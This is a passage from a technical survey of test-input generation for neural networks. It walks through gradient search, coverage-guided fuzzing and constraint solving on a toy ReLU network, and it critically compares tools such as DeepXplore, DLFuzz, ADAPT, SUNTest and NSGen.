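| 5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

While h3 is off, the two networks give identical outputs, so the first two terms of the objective cancel and only the coverage term contributes to the gradient. Once h3 is on, their outputs differ by exactly h3, and the gradient grows from 0.1 to 1.1. The fifth step moves the input to (1, 1), where the faulty network still classifies x1 as larger but the correct one does not, which reveals the fault.

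Without the coverage term, this search would never have left the seed. The search also depended on the random choice of network. If the tool had picked the faulty network as the one whose answer to change, the objective would have pushed h3 back down as soon as it became active, and the fifth step would have led to (0.1, 0).

This pair of networks is contrived. Real networks usually differ everywhere, so the disagreement terms give the search a direction from the start. But disagreements are harder to find when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues paired the digit classifier LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies of itself. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 iterations when the training sets differed by a single image. It needed an average of 616 iterations when they differed by 100 images, and about 70 when the copy had one extra filter per layer.

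A constraint can also prevent the search from activating a neuron. If the tool may only brighten or darken the image, it must change x1 and x2 by the same amount, and it uses the average of the gradient to choose between brightening and darkening. The gradient of h2 is −1 with respect to x1 and 1 with respect to x2, so the average is zero. No change in brightness can activate h2, although many valid inputs do.

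### When ReLU gives no gradient

The search above used the value of h3 before ReLU. The value after ReLU is 0 at both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3), so its gradient is zero and a search that follows it doesn't move. This affects every ReLU neuron that is off, which at threshold 0 means every neuron the current input doesn't activate.

Pei and colleagues define the coverage term as the neuron's output and do not discuss the zero gradient of inactive ReLU neurons, although they used a threshold of 0 in their main runs. Applied literally to a ReLU neuron, their formula gives a search direction only if the current input already activates the neuron. An uncovered neuron can already be active on the current input because the coverage record includes the generated tests but not the seeds. A higher threshold also helps a little, because at 0.25 a neuron with an activation of 0.1 counts as inactive but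 still has a usable gradient.

In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem because the formula for their tool, ADAPT, uses the neuron's weighted sum before its activation function, as in the worked search. The gradient can still be zero if all the ReLU neurons that feed into the target are off, because a small change to the input then does not reach it.

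### What DeepXplore's experiments measured

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on the fifteen networks from their comparison with code coverage, three for each of five datasets. With 2,000 seeds per network, the number of generated inputs that caused disagreement ranged from 789 for one PDF malware detector to 2,000 for each of the three Android malware detectors. If the constraints kept these inputs valid, each one reveals a fault in at least one network. The counts show that the search works, but they don't show that coverage contributed to it.

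The main coverage comparison used three sets of inputs, each 1% the size of the original test set. DeepXplore's inputs activated on average 34.4% more neurons than randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. The comparison did not count faults. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the coverage term, because the random inputs were unaltered, while DeepXplore's inputs had also been optimized to make the models disagree.

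The tool could also reach 100% neuron coverage quickly, taking about seven seconds from nine seeds on the digit classifiers. But for the image and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Coverage for those networks therefore excludes the neurons that a tester would most need a generator to activate.

In a further experiment, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore three times on 2,000 MNIST seeds, with the coverage term off (λ2 = 0) and on (λ2 = 1), and measured coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

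| Run | Disagreements, term off | Disagreements, term on | Coverage, off | Coverage, on | Distance from seed, off | Distance from seed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. If that is typical, most of the 34.4% advantage over random inputs came from other parts of the method. The number of disagreements fell in every run, by 12% overall.

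Pei and colleagues still count the experiment as a success for coverage because the inputs became more diverse. They argue that raw counts of disagreements are misleading, since tiny changes to one image can produce many examples of the same disagreement, and that the coverage term directs the search toward disagreements with other causes. The argument is reasonable, but their measure of diversity does not test it. They averaged the distance, summed over all pixels, between each generated image and its own seed, so two nearly identical images would both count as diverse if they were far from the seed. In this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the images, so a greater distance mostly means a stronger change in brightness. Nobody traced the causes of the disagreements, so the smaller sets may have contained more distinct faults.

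Other runs suggest a similar drawback. When Pei and colleagues raised λ2 from 0.5 to 3, finding the first disagreement took longer on all five datasets, for example 0.25 seconds instead of 0.09 on the PDF detectors. They also report that retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%, but this doesn't show whether coverage helps to find those inputs.

### DLFuzz and the choice of neurons

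To test a network without a second one for comparison, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, used a metamorphic check in which the harmless change is too small to see. Their objective pushes the image toward other classes while activating several neurons at once:

objective(x) = (sum of the scores of the k runner-up classes) − (score of the original class) + λ · (sum of the activations of m chosen neurons)

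By default, k is 4 and m is 10. DLFuzz calculates the gradient once for each seed and applies it up to three times. If an altered image raises coverage enough and stays close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to the list of seeds for further alteration. The required increase shrinks over time because new coverage becomes harder to find.

The tool offers four ways to choose the neurons:

- those that past tests activated often
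- those that past tests activated rarely
- those with the largest weights
- those whose activation is close to the threshold

The first is the default, which is odd for a tool meant to raise coverage, because it strengthens neurons that are already covered. These neurons usually have a gradient, so the ReLU problem rarely arises, but the search can activate other neurons only as a side effect. That doesn't happen in the small network. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), a search that strengthens h1 raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches (1, 0), where h2 and h3 are still off.

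On real networks, side effects seem to be common. Guo, Jiang and colleagues tried all four strategies on two image classifiers and found that they raised coverage about equally, with a slight lead for the default. On six image classifiers, starting from 20 images each, DLFuzz averaged 2.86% higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore and produced over four times as many adversarial examples, with 90% smaller alterations. The researchers checked all 366 adversarial examples and found none whose content had changed, so validity was not a concern. But the two tools differ in their oracle, their objective and the number of neurons they target, and nobody ran DLFuzz with λ = 0. The extra adversarial examples may simply come from the terms that push toward other classes.

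### ADAPT and the evidence against fixed strategies

Lee and colleagues implemented each way of choosing neurons in the same search program. Each version worked on a single network, followed the gradient of ten neurons and kept altered images that increased coverage. All versions used the same seeds, running time and limit on how far an image could change. "DeepXplore" in this study therefore means only its rule of picking neurons that have never been active, without the second network or the disagreement terms. A baseline picked ten neurons at random.

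No fixed rule did well in every setting. Under neuron coverage, DeepXplore's rule was the best of the fixed ones on LeNet-4, while a rotation of DLFuzz's strategies was best on LeNet-5. Under top-k neuron coverage, which ranks the neurons within each layer, every existing method covered less than the random baseline on both networks.

ADAPT instead learns during the test run which neurons to choose. It describes each neuron by 29 yes/no features, such as whether the neuron lies in the last quarter of the layers, has one of the largest weights, or has never been active. A strategy assigns each feature a weight between −1 and 1. A neuron's score is the sum of the weights for the features it has, and the search targets the ten neurons with the highest scores.

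ADAPT starts with 100 random strategies and records what each one covers. From the latest 300 records, it selects 50 good strategies, beginning with the smallest group that together covers the most. This selection can keep a strategy that covers only a few neurons if no other strategy covers them. ADAPT then randomly pairs the selected strategies, mixes the weights in each pair, adds a little noise, and runs the next 100.

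The gain in coverage was large on some networks. On VGG-19, which has 16,168 neurons, ADAPT reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next best method. On ResNet-50, top-k coverage rose only from 5.6% to 7.8%, but no other method exceeded 6%.

Lee and colleagues also counted adversarial examples, so their study is more informative about faults than the original DeepXplore comparison. The table gives the average number of them per seed image in the runs guided by neuron coverage, and then the number of distinct wrong labels for each image, summed over all images.

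| Neurons the search aims at | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 192 / 38 | 225 / 39 | 1,135 / 56 | 713 / 10 |
| Never active (DeepXplore) | 30 / 26 | 39 / 37 | 695 / 25 | 659 / 10 |
| Most often active (DLFuzz) | 542 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 4,713 / 9 | 598 / 8 |
| DLFuzz strategies in rotation | 424 / 33 | 184 / 45 | 2,131 / 100 | 1,095 / 11 |
| Learned (ADAPT) | 951 / 73 | 3,975 / 109 | 5,301 / 265 | 1,925 / 15 |

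The first two rows differ only in whether the search targets inactive neurons or any neurons. Targeting inactive ones produced fewer adversarial examples on all four networks, and never more wrong labels. In the runs guided by top-k coverage, targeting inactive neurons did slightly better on the two larger networks and much worse on the two smaller ones. This is fairly direct evidence that inactivity alone is a poor reason to choose a neuron, although both versions used coverage to decide which images to keep.

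Counts of adversarial examples need careful interpretation because they can include many similar images. In the third row, DLFuzz's default produced almost as many adversarial examples as ADAPT on VGG-19 but only 9 distinct wrong labels, because it kept strengthening the same neurons and generated similar images. Lee and colleagues found that coverage was much more closely related to the variety of wrong labels than to the number of adversarial examples. On VGG-19, the methods ranked in the same order by coverage as by number of distinct wrong labels.

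ADAPT is the strongest evidence for coverage as a goal, since it selects its strategies by what they cover and still found the most wrong labels on every network. On both LeNet networks, however, part of its guidance also came from faults it had already found. One of its 29 features records whether a neuron was active when an earlier adversarial example appeared, and this became one of the three most useful features on those networks.

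The learned weights also contradict the older rules. On the LeNet networks, ADAPT learned to avoid the most often active neurons, which DLFuzz prioritizes. On VGG-19, "never active" was among the three least useful features, perhaps because many such neurons cannot be activated by small changes to an image. Choosing neurons in the last quarter of the layers worked well on three networks but poorly on VGG-19, where the last layers are fully connected.

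### Aiming at neurons linked to known errors

In *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) present SUNTest, a tool that targets "suspicious" neurons, which tend to be active when the network gets its own training examples wrong, instead of choosing neurons by how often they have been active. They argue that covering more neurons does not necessarily exercise the logic behind a network's mistakes, and that a generator should look for that logic directly.

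The method comes from program debugging, where a line that runs mostly in failing tests is a likely place for the bug. SUNTest first gives each neuron its own threshold. It divides the neuron's range on the training data into 1,000 intervals and averages the positions of the 100 fullest ones. It then counts how often the neuron was active and inactive on correctly and incorrectly classified examples. One standard formula for turning these counts into a score is Ochiai:

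suspiciousness(n) = (errors with n active) / √(all errors × all inputs with n active)

Suppose the small network's training data consisted of the four tests from the last section, all correct, plus (0.8, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.8), both wrong. At threshold 0, h3 was active on both errors and on one correct input, so its score is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. The score for h2 is 0.50, and the score for h1 is 0 because it was never active on an error. The formula ranks h3, the defective neuron, first. With the four correct tests alone, every error count would be zero and the formula could not rank the neurons.

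SUNTest scores the neurons in one layer near the output and keeps the top 10%. To check that these neurons matter, Guo, Tao and colleagues reversed the signs of their weights in eight image classifiers. Error rates on mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images fell by 2.9 percentage points on average.

SUNTest generates inputs without following a gradient. It applies one of ten image changes, including noise, blurring, rotation and shifts in position, and keeps the result if a fitness score rises. The score adds up the activations of the suspicious neurons and, once the tool has found some errors, is also higher for images whose activations differ from those of the images that caused them. SUNTest gives higher priority to changes that have produced new kinds of error.

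With 200 seeds and five rounds of alteration, SUNTest found on average 100 more faults per network than DLFuzz and 311 more than ADAPT. It also found 29 more fault types than DLFuzz and 60 more than ADAPT, where a type is a pair of true and predicted labels, such as a 3 classified as a 5. DLFuzz found more faults than SUNTest on one of the eight networks, a small classifier of colour photographs. DLFuzz also found more faults on average when both tools started from images that the network classified with low confidence.

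These margins partly reflect differences other than the choice of neurons. SUNTest may rotate and blur an image, while the other tools make small changes to pixels. Larger changes cause more errors but can also damage the image. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, SUNTest scored between 53 and 70 on the four datasets and DLFuzz between 2 and 4. Guo, Tao and colleagues consider this acceptable, because a rotated or shifted object is still recognisable, and SUNTest did better on a second measure that rewards clear and varied images. The comparison also fixed the number of seeds and rounds rather than the time, and SUNTest ran 5 to 37 times longer than ADAPT, not counting a preliminary analysis of half an hour to three hours.

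A cleaner test kept SUNTest's image changes but replaced the suspicious neurons, those linked to known errors, with random ones. This version revealed significantly fewer faults on all eight networks. In the coverage-guided runs by Lee and colleagues, however, random neurons did better than neurons that had never been active. The two studies used different networks and search methods, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking, but both suggest that a neuron's link to past errors predicts new faults better than its inactivity in past tests.

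## Mutation and fuzzing guided by coverage

Coverage-guided fuzzing works like SUNTest, except that an altered input has to raise coverage instead of SUNTest's score. Security testers had long used it to find crashes in ordinary programs before researchers adapted it to neural networks. A fuzzer only checks whether coverage rose, so it still works when an inactive ReLU neuron has zero gradient.

### The fuzzing loop

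A fuzzer starts with a pool of seed inputs and a record of the targets they reach. It repeats these steps until it runs out of time or rounds:

1. Pick a seed from the pool.
2. Alter it at random, for instance by blurring an image.
3. Discard the result if the alteration exceeds a set limit.
4. Run the network on the altered input and record the activations.
5. Check the output against the oracle, and report a fault if it is wrong.
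6. If the input reaches an uncovered target, update the coverage record and add the input to the pool.

The last step lets alterations accumulate, because an input that joins the pool can become the seed for another alteration. How well this works depends on the coverage criterion. Suppose the small network's pool holds the two original tests, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4), and one alteration can change each number by at most 0.1. Under neuron coverage at threshold 0, no single alteration of either test activates h2 or h3, so the fuzzer discards every input it generates and keeps starting from the same two tests.

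If the criterion instead divides each neuron's range from 0 to 1 into ten sections, it provides intermediate targets. The first input in the table is an alteration of (0.9, 0.4), and each later input is an alteration of the one above it.

| Kept input | h1 | h3 | Newly filled sections | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0 | one of h1 | 0.45 | yes |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.1 | one of h3 | 0.5 | yes |
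| (1, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.2 | one of each | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.3 | one of each | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.4 | one of each | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | one of each | 0.5 | no |

The fuzzer finds a fault after six alterations without targeting h3. Unlike a gradient search, it keeps an altered input that reaches any uncovered target. It would therefore also have kept (0.9, 0.1), which fills a new section of h1 but leads away from the fault. The table shows a lucky sequence, and a real run would discard many inputs between these six.

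### Altering the input

DeepTest, a tool by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), tests networks that steer a car from camera images. It alters the images to imitate what a camera might record on the road, such as different lighting, a shifted or tilted view, blur, fog and rain. Its greedy search applies two random alterations to an image and keeps the result if neuron coverage rises. It tries successful alterations again on the same image before trying others. After a set number of failures, it moves on to the image it kept most recently.

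Tian and colleagues ran DeepTest on three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. They started from 100 seed images and counted a neuron as active above 0.2. For comparison, they made 7,000 images from the same seeds without guidance.

| Network or part of one | Coverage, 100 seeds | Coverage, 7,000 unguided images | Coverage, guided search | Images the guided search kept |
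|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, image part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 254 |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 221 |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 864 |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% | 864 |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 864 |

A few hundred guided images achieved higher coverage than 7,000 unguided ones. But each guided image had at least two alterations and could be altered again, while each unguided image had only one. The higher coverage may come from combining alterations, which a fuzzer could also do without using coverage as a guide. The count of guided images also excludes those the search tried and discarded.

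Several steering angles can be safe, so DeepTest's oracle reports a fault only if the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's is more than λ times the network's average squared error on unaltered images. At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 faults, of which 820 came from the guided search. Fog alone produced 4,448, without guidance from coverage. A manual check found 130 of the reported faults to be safe driving, including 46 from the guided search.

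These totals depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduces the faults found with single alterations from 23,391 to 3, but those found by the guided search only from 1,148 to 597. The guided search stacks alterations, which apparently causes larger steering errors. Stacked alterations are also harder to judge, since the correct steering angle may change when the view changes a lot. Tian and colleagues left out single alterations that raised the average error too far, but did not apply this filter to the guided search.

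Most fuzzers for image classifiers limit pixel changes instead. DeepHunter, a fuzzer by Xie and colleagues, restricts both the number of changed pixels and the size of the change. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lets an alteration change pixels by any amount if it affects less than a small share, α, of them. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white. At β = 0.4, a fuzzer could brighten a whole image by up to 101 levels. The rule doesn't check whether the image keeps its meaning, so a small black patch over the only distinguishing stroke of a digit would pass.

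*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) trains a network to alter images, aiming to preserve their content. It uses CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate images from one collection into the style of another and back, with the two halves of a split dataset as the collections. To alter an image, CAGFuzz translates it into the style of the other half and back, which leaves it slightly changed. It then compares the altered images with the original using features extracted by VGG-19, and passes on the five most similar.

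CAGFuzz reached higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore and DeepHunter on six of nine classifiers. The gains on large networks were small. On VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, CAGFuzz raised coverage from 13.3% to 14.5%, while DeepHunter reached 14.1%. Zhang and colleagues also counted wrong outputs among 2,000 altered images per dataset, all made from images the networks had classified correctly.

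| Dataset | DeepXplore | DeepHunter | CAGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 670 | 894 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 20 | 193 | 284 |
| ImageNet | 18 | 456 | 720 |

Zhang and colleagues had no access to DeepHunter's code, so they programmed eight of its image changes themselves and used those as "DeepHunter" in this comparison. The methods therefore differ in how they alter images, and the comparison did not include a version of CAGFuzz without coverage guidance. The MNIST results suggest that the alterations mattered more than coverage. DeepXplore had higher coverage than CAGFuzz on two of the three digit classifiers, yet it produced 34 wrong outputs, compared with 894 for CAGFuzz.

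### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer that picks seeds at random may spend much of its time on images that no longer yield new coverage. CAGFuzz favours recently added images because one that has just reached a new target may be close to other new targets. An image's weight shrinks by a factor of e for each unit of time in the pool, so an image one unit older than another has about 37% of its weight.

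DeepHunter also introduced new strategies for choosing seeds. Li and colleagues combine two considerations in their own rule. One score falls each time the fuzzer picks a seed:

P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(a·x + b))

Here x is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and a and b are settings, with a above zero. The other score depends on g, the coverage gained in the last round:

P2 = g^(1 / (1 + c⁴/C³))

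where c is the current round and C the planned number of rounds. The exponent shrinks as the run goes on, which makes small gains count for more. In a run of 16 rounds, a gain of one percentage point scores 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 0.76 at the end. The final score is a weighted average that shifts from P1 to P2 over the run.

To test this rule, Li and colleagues changed only how an existing fuzzer, DeepSmartFuzzer, chooses seeds. They ran 16 batches of 256 images with seeds chosen at random, from clusters of similar images, and by their own rule. On VGG-16, k-multisection coverage rose from 24.6% to 46.8%, 50.5% and 50.9% respectively. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 54.4%, 53.4% and 62.6%. This is a fair test of seed choice, although it measured coverage rather than faults. Coverage guided all three versions, so the test does not measure the effect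 of that guidance.

### Deciding what to keep

Coverage-guided fuzzers use coverage to decide which mutated inputs to keep, but not every rule for keeping them rewards reaching uncovered targets. As Zhang and colleagues explain it, CAGFuzz keeps an altered image if it activates more neurons than the image it came from, for instance 35 instead of 32. It keeps the image even if other images have already covered all 35.

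TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, treats the activations on an input as a point in space rather than checking them against a list of neurons to cover. It keeps the input if this point is farther than a chosen distance from every recorded point. An approximate search for the nearest point keeps the check fast. In the small network, the activations on the faulty input (0.8, 0.9) are 0.55 from those of the nearest original test, so a limit of 0.4 would admit it. TensorFuzz would then discard the correct input (0.6, 1.0), whose activations are only 0.32 from the new point. If the inputs arrived in the opposite order, it would keep the correct one and discard the faulty one, though a fuzzer that checks the oracle first would still report the fault.

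Coverage under this rule is a count of recorded points with no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. TensorFuzz adds noise to images to create new inputs. Its reported findings include numerical errors, disagreements between a network and a lower-precision copy, and bad behaviour in a character-level language model.

Li and colleagues treat k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage as three goals of a single search, without making each uncovered neuron a separate goal. They do this because the criteria can conflict. On any one input, a neuron's activation cannot lie both inside and outside its training range, so a mutation that increases k-multisection coverage may not increase boundary coverage.

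The search works on a population of 40 candidates. Each candidate specifies which areas of the image to change, whether to apply blur, brightness or contrast, and how strongly. In each of 40 generations, the search favours candidates for which no other candidate is better on one goal without being worse on another. It then combines pairs of them and adds random changes. If a candidate breaks the pixel limit, a second search rebuilds it one image area at a time and continues only while coverage rises.

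The table shows k-multisection coverage, then the number of wrong outputs among 1,024 altered images, counted in separate runs. For the three older fuzzers, those runs were guided by k-multisection coverage.

| Network | Start | Many-objective search | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 37.8% | 86.5% / 87 | 80.2% / 92 | 84.0% / 101 | 75.9% / 78 |
| LeNet-5 | 36.3% | 83.6% / 62 | 77.9% / 48 | 71.7% / 43 | 69.9% / 21 |
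| CIFAR-10 classifier | 25.4% | 62.7% / 662 | 57.0% / 610 | 53.4% / 622 | 50.1% / 601 |
| VGG-16 | 24.6% | 50.0% / 547 | 48.4% / 531 | 41.1% / 507 | 40.0% / 481 |

The many-objective search covered the most on all four networks, but on LeNet-1 it found fewer wrong outputs than two of the others. The fuzzers altered inputs in different ways, and DeepHunter and TensorFuzz took the least time. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the differences in wrong outputs are small compared with its 22% error rate on unaltered test images. Those errors would account for about 230 of the 1,024 unless the experiment excluded them.

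Pursuing several goals probably did not produce the gain in coverage. When Li and colleagues compared the basic many-objective search with DeepSmartFuzzer's own search, which pursues one criterion at a time, k-multisection coverage differed by −1.4 to +2.9 percentage points across six networks. With the new rule for choosing seeds, DeepSmartFuzzer reached 50.9% on VGG-16 and 62.6% on the CIFAR-10 classifier, practically the same as the full method. If those runs are comparable, choosing better seeds was enough to produce the gain.

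NSGen, a fuzzer from 2024, bases its keep rule on what neurons respond to. Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, argue that several neurons often respond to the same thing, so activating another one may add nothing new. NSGen first collects the 15 images that activate each neuron most strongly and has a language generator describe what they share, such as "beak" or "stripes". For each altered image, it then works as follows:

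1. Find the neuron that contributed most to the network's answer in each of several layers.
2. Join the descriptions of these neurons and the predicted label into a sentence of the form "a photo of … with …".
3. Do the same for the seed image.
4. Convert both sentences into lists of numbers with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and measure how similar they are.
5. Keep the altered image if the similarity is below a threshold.

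NSGen compares each image with its seed, not with earlier tests, so it can keep a hundred images that all differ from their seeds in the same way. An ordinary coverage criterion would not reward this repetition.

Huang and colleagues tested NSGen against 12 coverage criteria on three image classifiers and four datasets. Every rule used the same alterations, 1,000 seeds, and a limit of 10,000 rounds or six hours. They repeated each run five times. In a further experiment, they kept exactly 1,000 inputs per rule. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where "classes" is the number of the 1,000 classes that appear among the faults.

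| Keep rule | Faults / inputs kept, full run | Classes, full run | Faults among 1,000 kept | Classes among 1,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3,160 / 4,041 | 647 | 666 | 339 |
| k-multisection | 6,877 / 10,000 | 709 | 533 | 281 |
| Boundary coverage | 6,008 / 8,554 | 750 | 520 | 273 |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 7,824 / 10,000 | 720 | 559 | 291 |
| NLC (layer-wide activity) | 6,651 / 9,980 | 717 | 503 | 269 |
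| NSGen | 9,815 / 9,935 | 751 | 957 | 409 |

Because the alterations, seeds and limits were the same, this design isolates the keep rule much better than the comparisons above. It does not show whether guidance helps at all, since no run kept altered images regardless of their activations. It also counts faults only among kept inputs, so a rule that keeps few inputs can reveal few faults. This explains why neuron coverage is last in the full run but second only to NSGen when every rule keeps 1,000 inputs. (To get that many, the experimenters had to reset the coverage record whenever a rule reached its maximum.)

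Top-k patterns, one of the 12 rules, probably did not work as intended. It kept at most one input on every network and then reported full coverage, whereas in *DeepGauge* almost every ImageNet photograph produced a new pattern.

NSGen's lead is also partly due to the predicted label in the sentence it compares. An altered image that changes the label is more likely to fall below the threshold, and the experiment counts most such images as faults. Huang and colleagues tried a version that compares the two sets of important neurons directly, without descriptions and so presumably without the label. The number of faults it found on ResNet-50 with ImageNet fell to 6,925, about as many as under k-multisection coverage. The descriptions may still contribute something, but the experiment changes them and the label together, so it doesn't isolate their effect.

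### Near-duplicate faults

After the fuzzer finds the small network's fault at (1, 1), further small changes to the input produce (0.95, 1), (0.9, 1) and (0.95, 0.95). The network gets all four inputs wrong because of the weight of h3. A developer would learn no more about the defect from thousands of such failures than from these four.

The loop tends to produce such duplicates. An altered image in the pool can serve as a seed even if the network already gets it wrong, and images made from it inherit the alteration that caused the error. NSGen works this way, and its 9,815 faults on ResNet-50 come from only 1,000 seeds, almost ten per seed on average. Similarly, 4,112 of DeepTest's 6,339 faults are foggy images that one network, Rambo, got wrong, and they may all reflect a single weakness in fog.

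Counting classes instead of faults removes some of the repetition. In the full run, NSGen produced 3,807 more faults than boundary coverage but reached only one more class (751 versus 750). When each method kept 1,000 inputs, NSGen produced 44% more faults than neuron coverage and reached 21% more classes.

A class is still a rough stand-in for a defect. One defect, such as a reliance on background colour, can cause errors in dozens of classes, while two unrelated defects can both make a network mistake a cat for a dog. The SUNTest experiments count pairs of true and predicted labels, which is finer but has the same problem. In the small network, the cause is clear because changing one weight corrects every wrong output. In a trained network with millions of weights, a tester would have to repair the network for one group of faults and then check which other groups also disappear.

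## Solving for an input that has a chosen activation pattern

When a fuzzer or gradient search fails to cover an activation pattern, a constraint solver can sometimes determine whether any input produces it. The tester writes the pattern as a set of equations and inequalities, and the solver either returns an input that satisfies them or proves that none exists. This works because a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off.

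### One linear formula for each pattern

If we know which neurons are on, we can replace every ReLU with either its weighted sum or zero. In the small network, with h1 off and both h2 and h3 on, this gives:

output = −(x2 − x1) + (x1 + x2 − 1.5) = 2x1 − 1.5

The formula holds for every input with this pattern, and it shows which of these inputs expose the fault. The output is positive whenever x1 is above 0.75, even though x2 is always larger than x1 in this pattern.

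The conditions for having the pattern are linear too. For h2 to be on, x2 − x1 must be positive, and for h3 to be on, x1 + x2 − 1.5 must be positive. Finding the closest input that meets such conditions is a linear program, meaning the constraints and the quantity to minimise are both linear. Standard solvers handle linear programs with thousands of variables.

### Solving for the uncovered pattern

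Suppose the tester starts from the existing test (0.9, 0.8), where h1 and h3 are on, and wants the nearest input with h1 off and h2 and h3 on. Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities such as "greater than zero", so the tester requires active neurons to reach at least 0.02. Let d be the larger of the changes to x1 and x2. The program is to minimise d subject to:

- x1 − x2 ≤ 0 (h1 off)
- x2 − x1 ≥ 0.02 (h2 on)
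- x1 + x2 − 1.5 ≥ 0.02 (h3 on)
- x1 within d of 0.9, and x2 within d of 0.8
- x1 and x2 between 0 and 1

At the start, x2 is 0.1 below x1, and it must end up 0.02 above x1. The smallest change splits this shift of 0.12 equally between the two, which gives (0.84, 0.86) and d = 0.06. The output there is 2 × 0.84 − 1.5 = 0.18, which is positive even though x2 is larger, so the new test reveals the fault.

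Without the margin, the solver would have returned (0.85, 0.85), where h2 is exactly zero. Only h3 is on at that input, a pattern that random inputs almost never produce. A solver can target this pattern because x1 = x2 is a linear constraint.

Whether the solution reveals a fault depends on the starting point. From (0.2, 0.8), the nearest input with h2 and h3 on is (0.52, 1), and its output of −0.46 is correct. The tester could add the constraint 2x1 − 1.5 ≥ 0.02 so that every solution reveals a fault, but this works only because the correct answer is known for the whole region, which is usually not the case for images.

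Now suppose the tester wants both h1 and h2 to be on. The constraints are x1 − x2 ≥ 0.02 and x2 − x1 ≥ 0.02. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.04, which is false, so no input satisfies both. Any positive margin leads to the same contradiction. The tester can therefore remove this target from the coverage report.

### The sign-sign criterion

Solvers are most useful for targets that other methods rarely reach by chance. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* defines such targets by adapting modified condition/decision coverage, a rule that avionics software guidance applies to the most critical programs. The rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, in the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", if b is not 0 and c is not 4, changing a from 5 to 2 changes the outcome from true to false, which shows the effect of the first condition. Four well-chosen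 tests are enough for all three conditions.

In a neural network, each neuron counts as a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons under the sign-sign criterion if:

- the condition neuron switches between on and off,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and
- the decision neuron switches too.

In the small network, we can treat the output as the decision. Between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), h3 switches on, h1 stays off and h2 stays on, while the output rises from −0.2 to 0.1. These inputs cover the pair of h3 and the output, and the network's decision on the second input is wrong. In a correct network, h3 would have no influence on the output, and no two inputs could cover this pair.

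A decision neuron deep inside a trained network has no known correct state, so covering a pair there means only that one neuron can change the other's state. The tester still has to check the final output.

The other three criteria in the family replace one or both switches with a change in value:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | switches |
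| Value-sign | changes in value, keeps its state | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | changes in value, keeps its state |
| Value-value | changes in value, keeps its state | changes in value, keeps its state |

In all four, the rest of the condition neuron's layer keeps its state. The tester decides how large a change in value has to be to count. In the small network, (0.7, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9) have the same hidden pattern, but the output rises from −0.1 to 0.1, so they cover value-sign targets. Pattern coverage would treat them as equivalent, although the network's output is wrong only for the second.

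### Encoding part of a pattern

The linear program has a variable for each pixel and further variables for the neurons. If u is a neuron's weighted sum and v its activation after ReLU, the constraints are:

- u = (weights × activations of the previous layer) + bias
- if the neuron should be on: u ≥ 0 and v = u
- if the neuron should be off: u < 0 and v = 0

To activate a particular neuron, the program takes an existing test, keeps the state of every neuron in earlier layers, and reverses the target's state. It leaves out later layers and the other neurons in the target's layer because they don't affect the target. For a sign-sign pair, it reverses the states of both neurons and also keeps those of the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer. The program then minimises the largest change to any pixel, rather than the ordinary straight-line distance, because the measure has to be linear.

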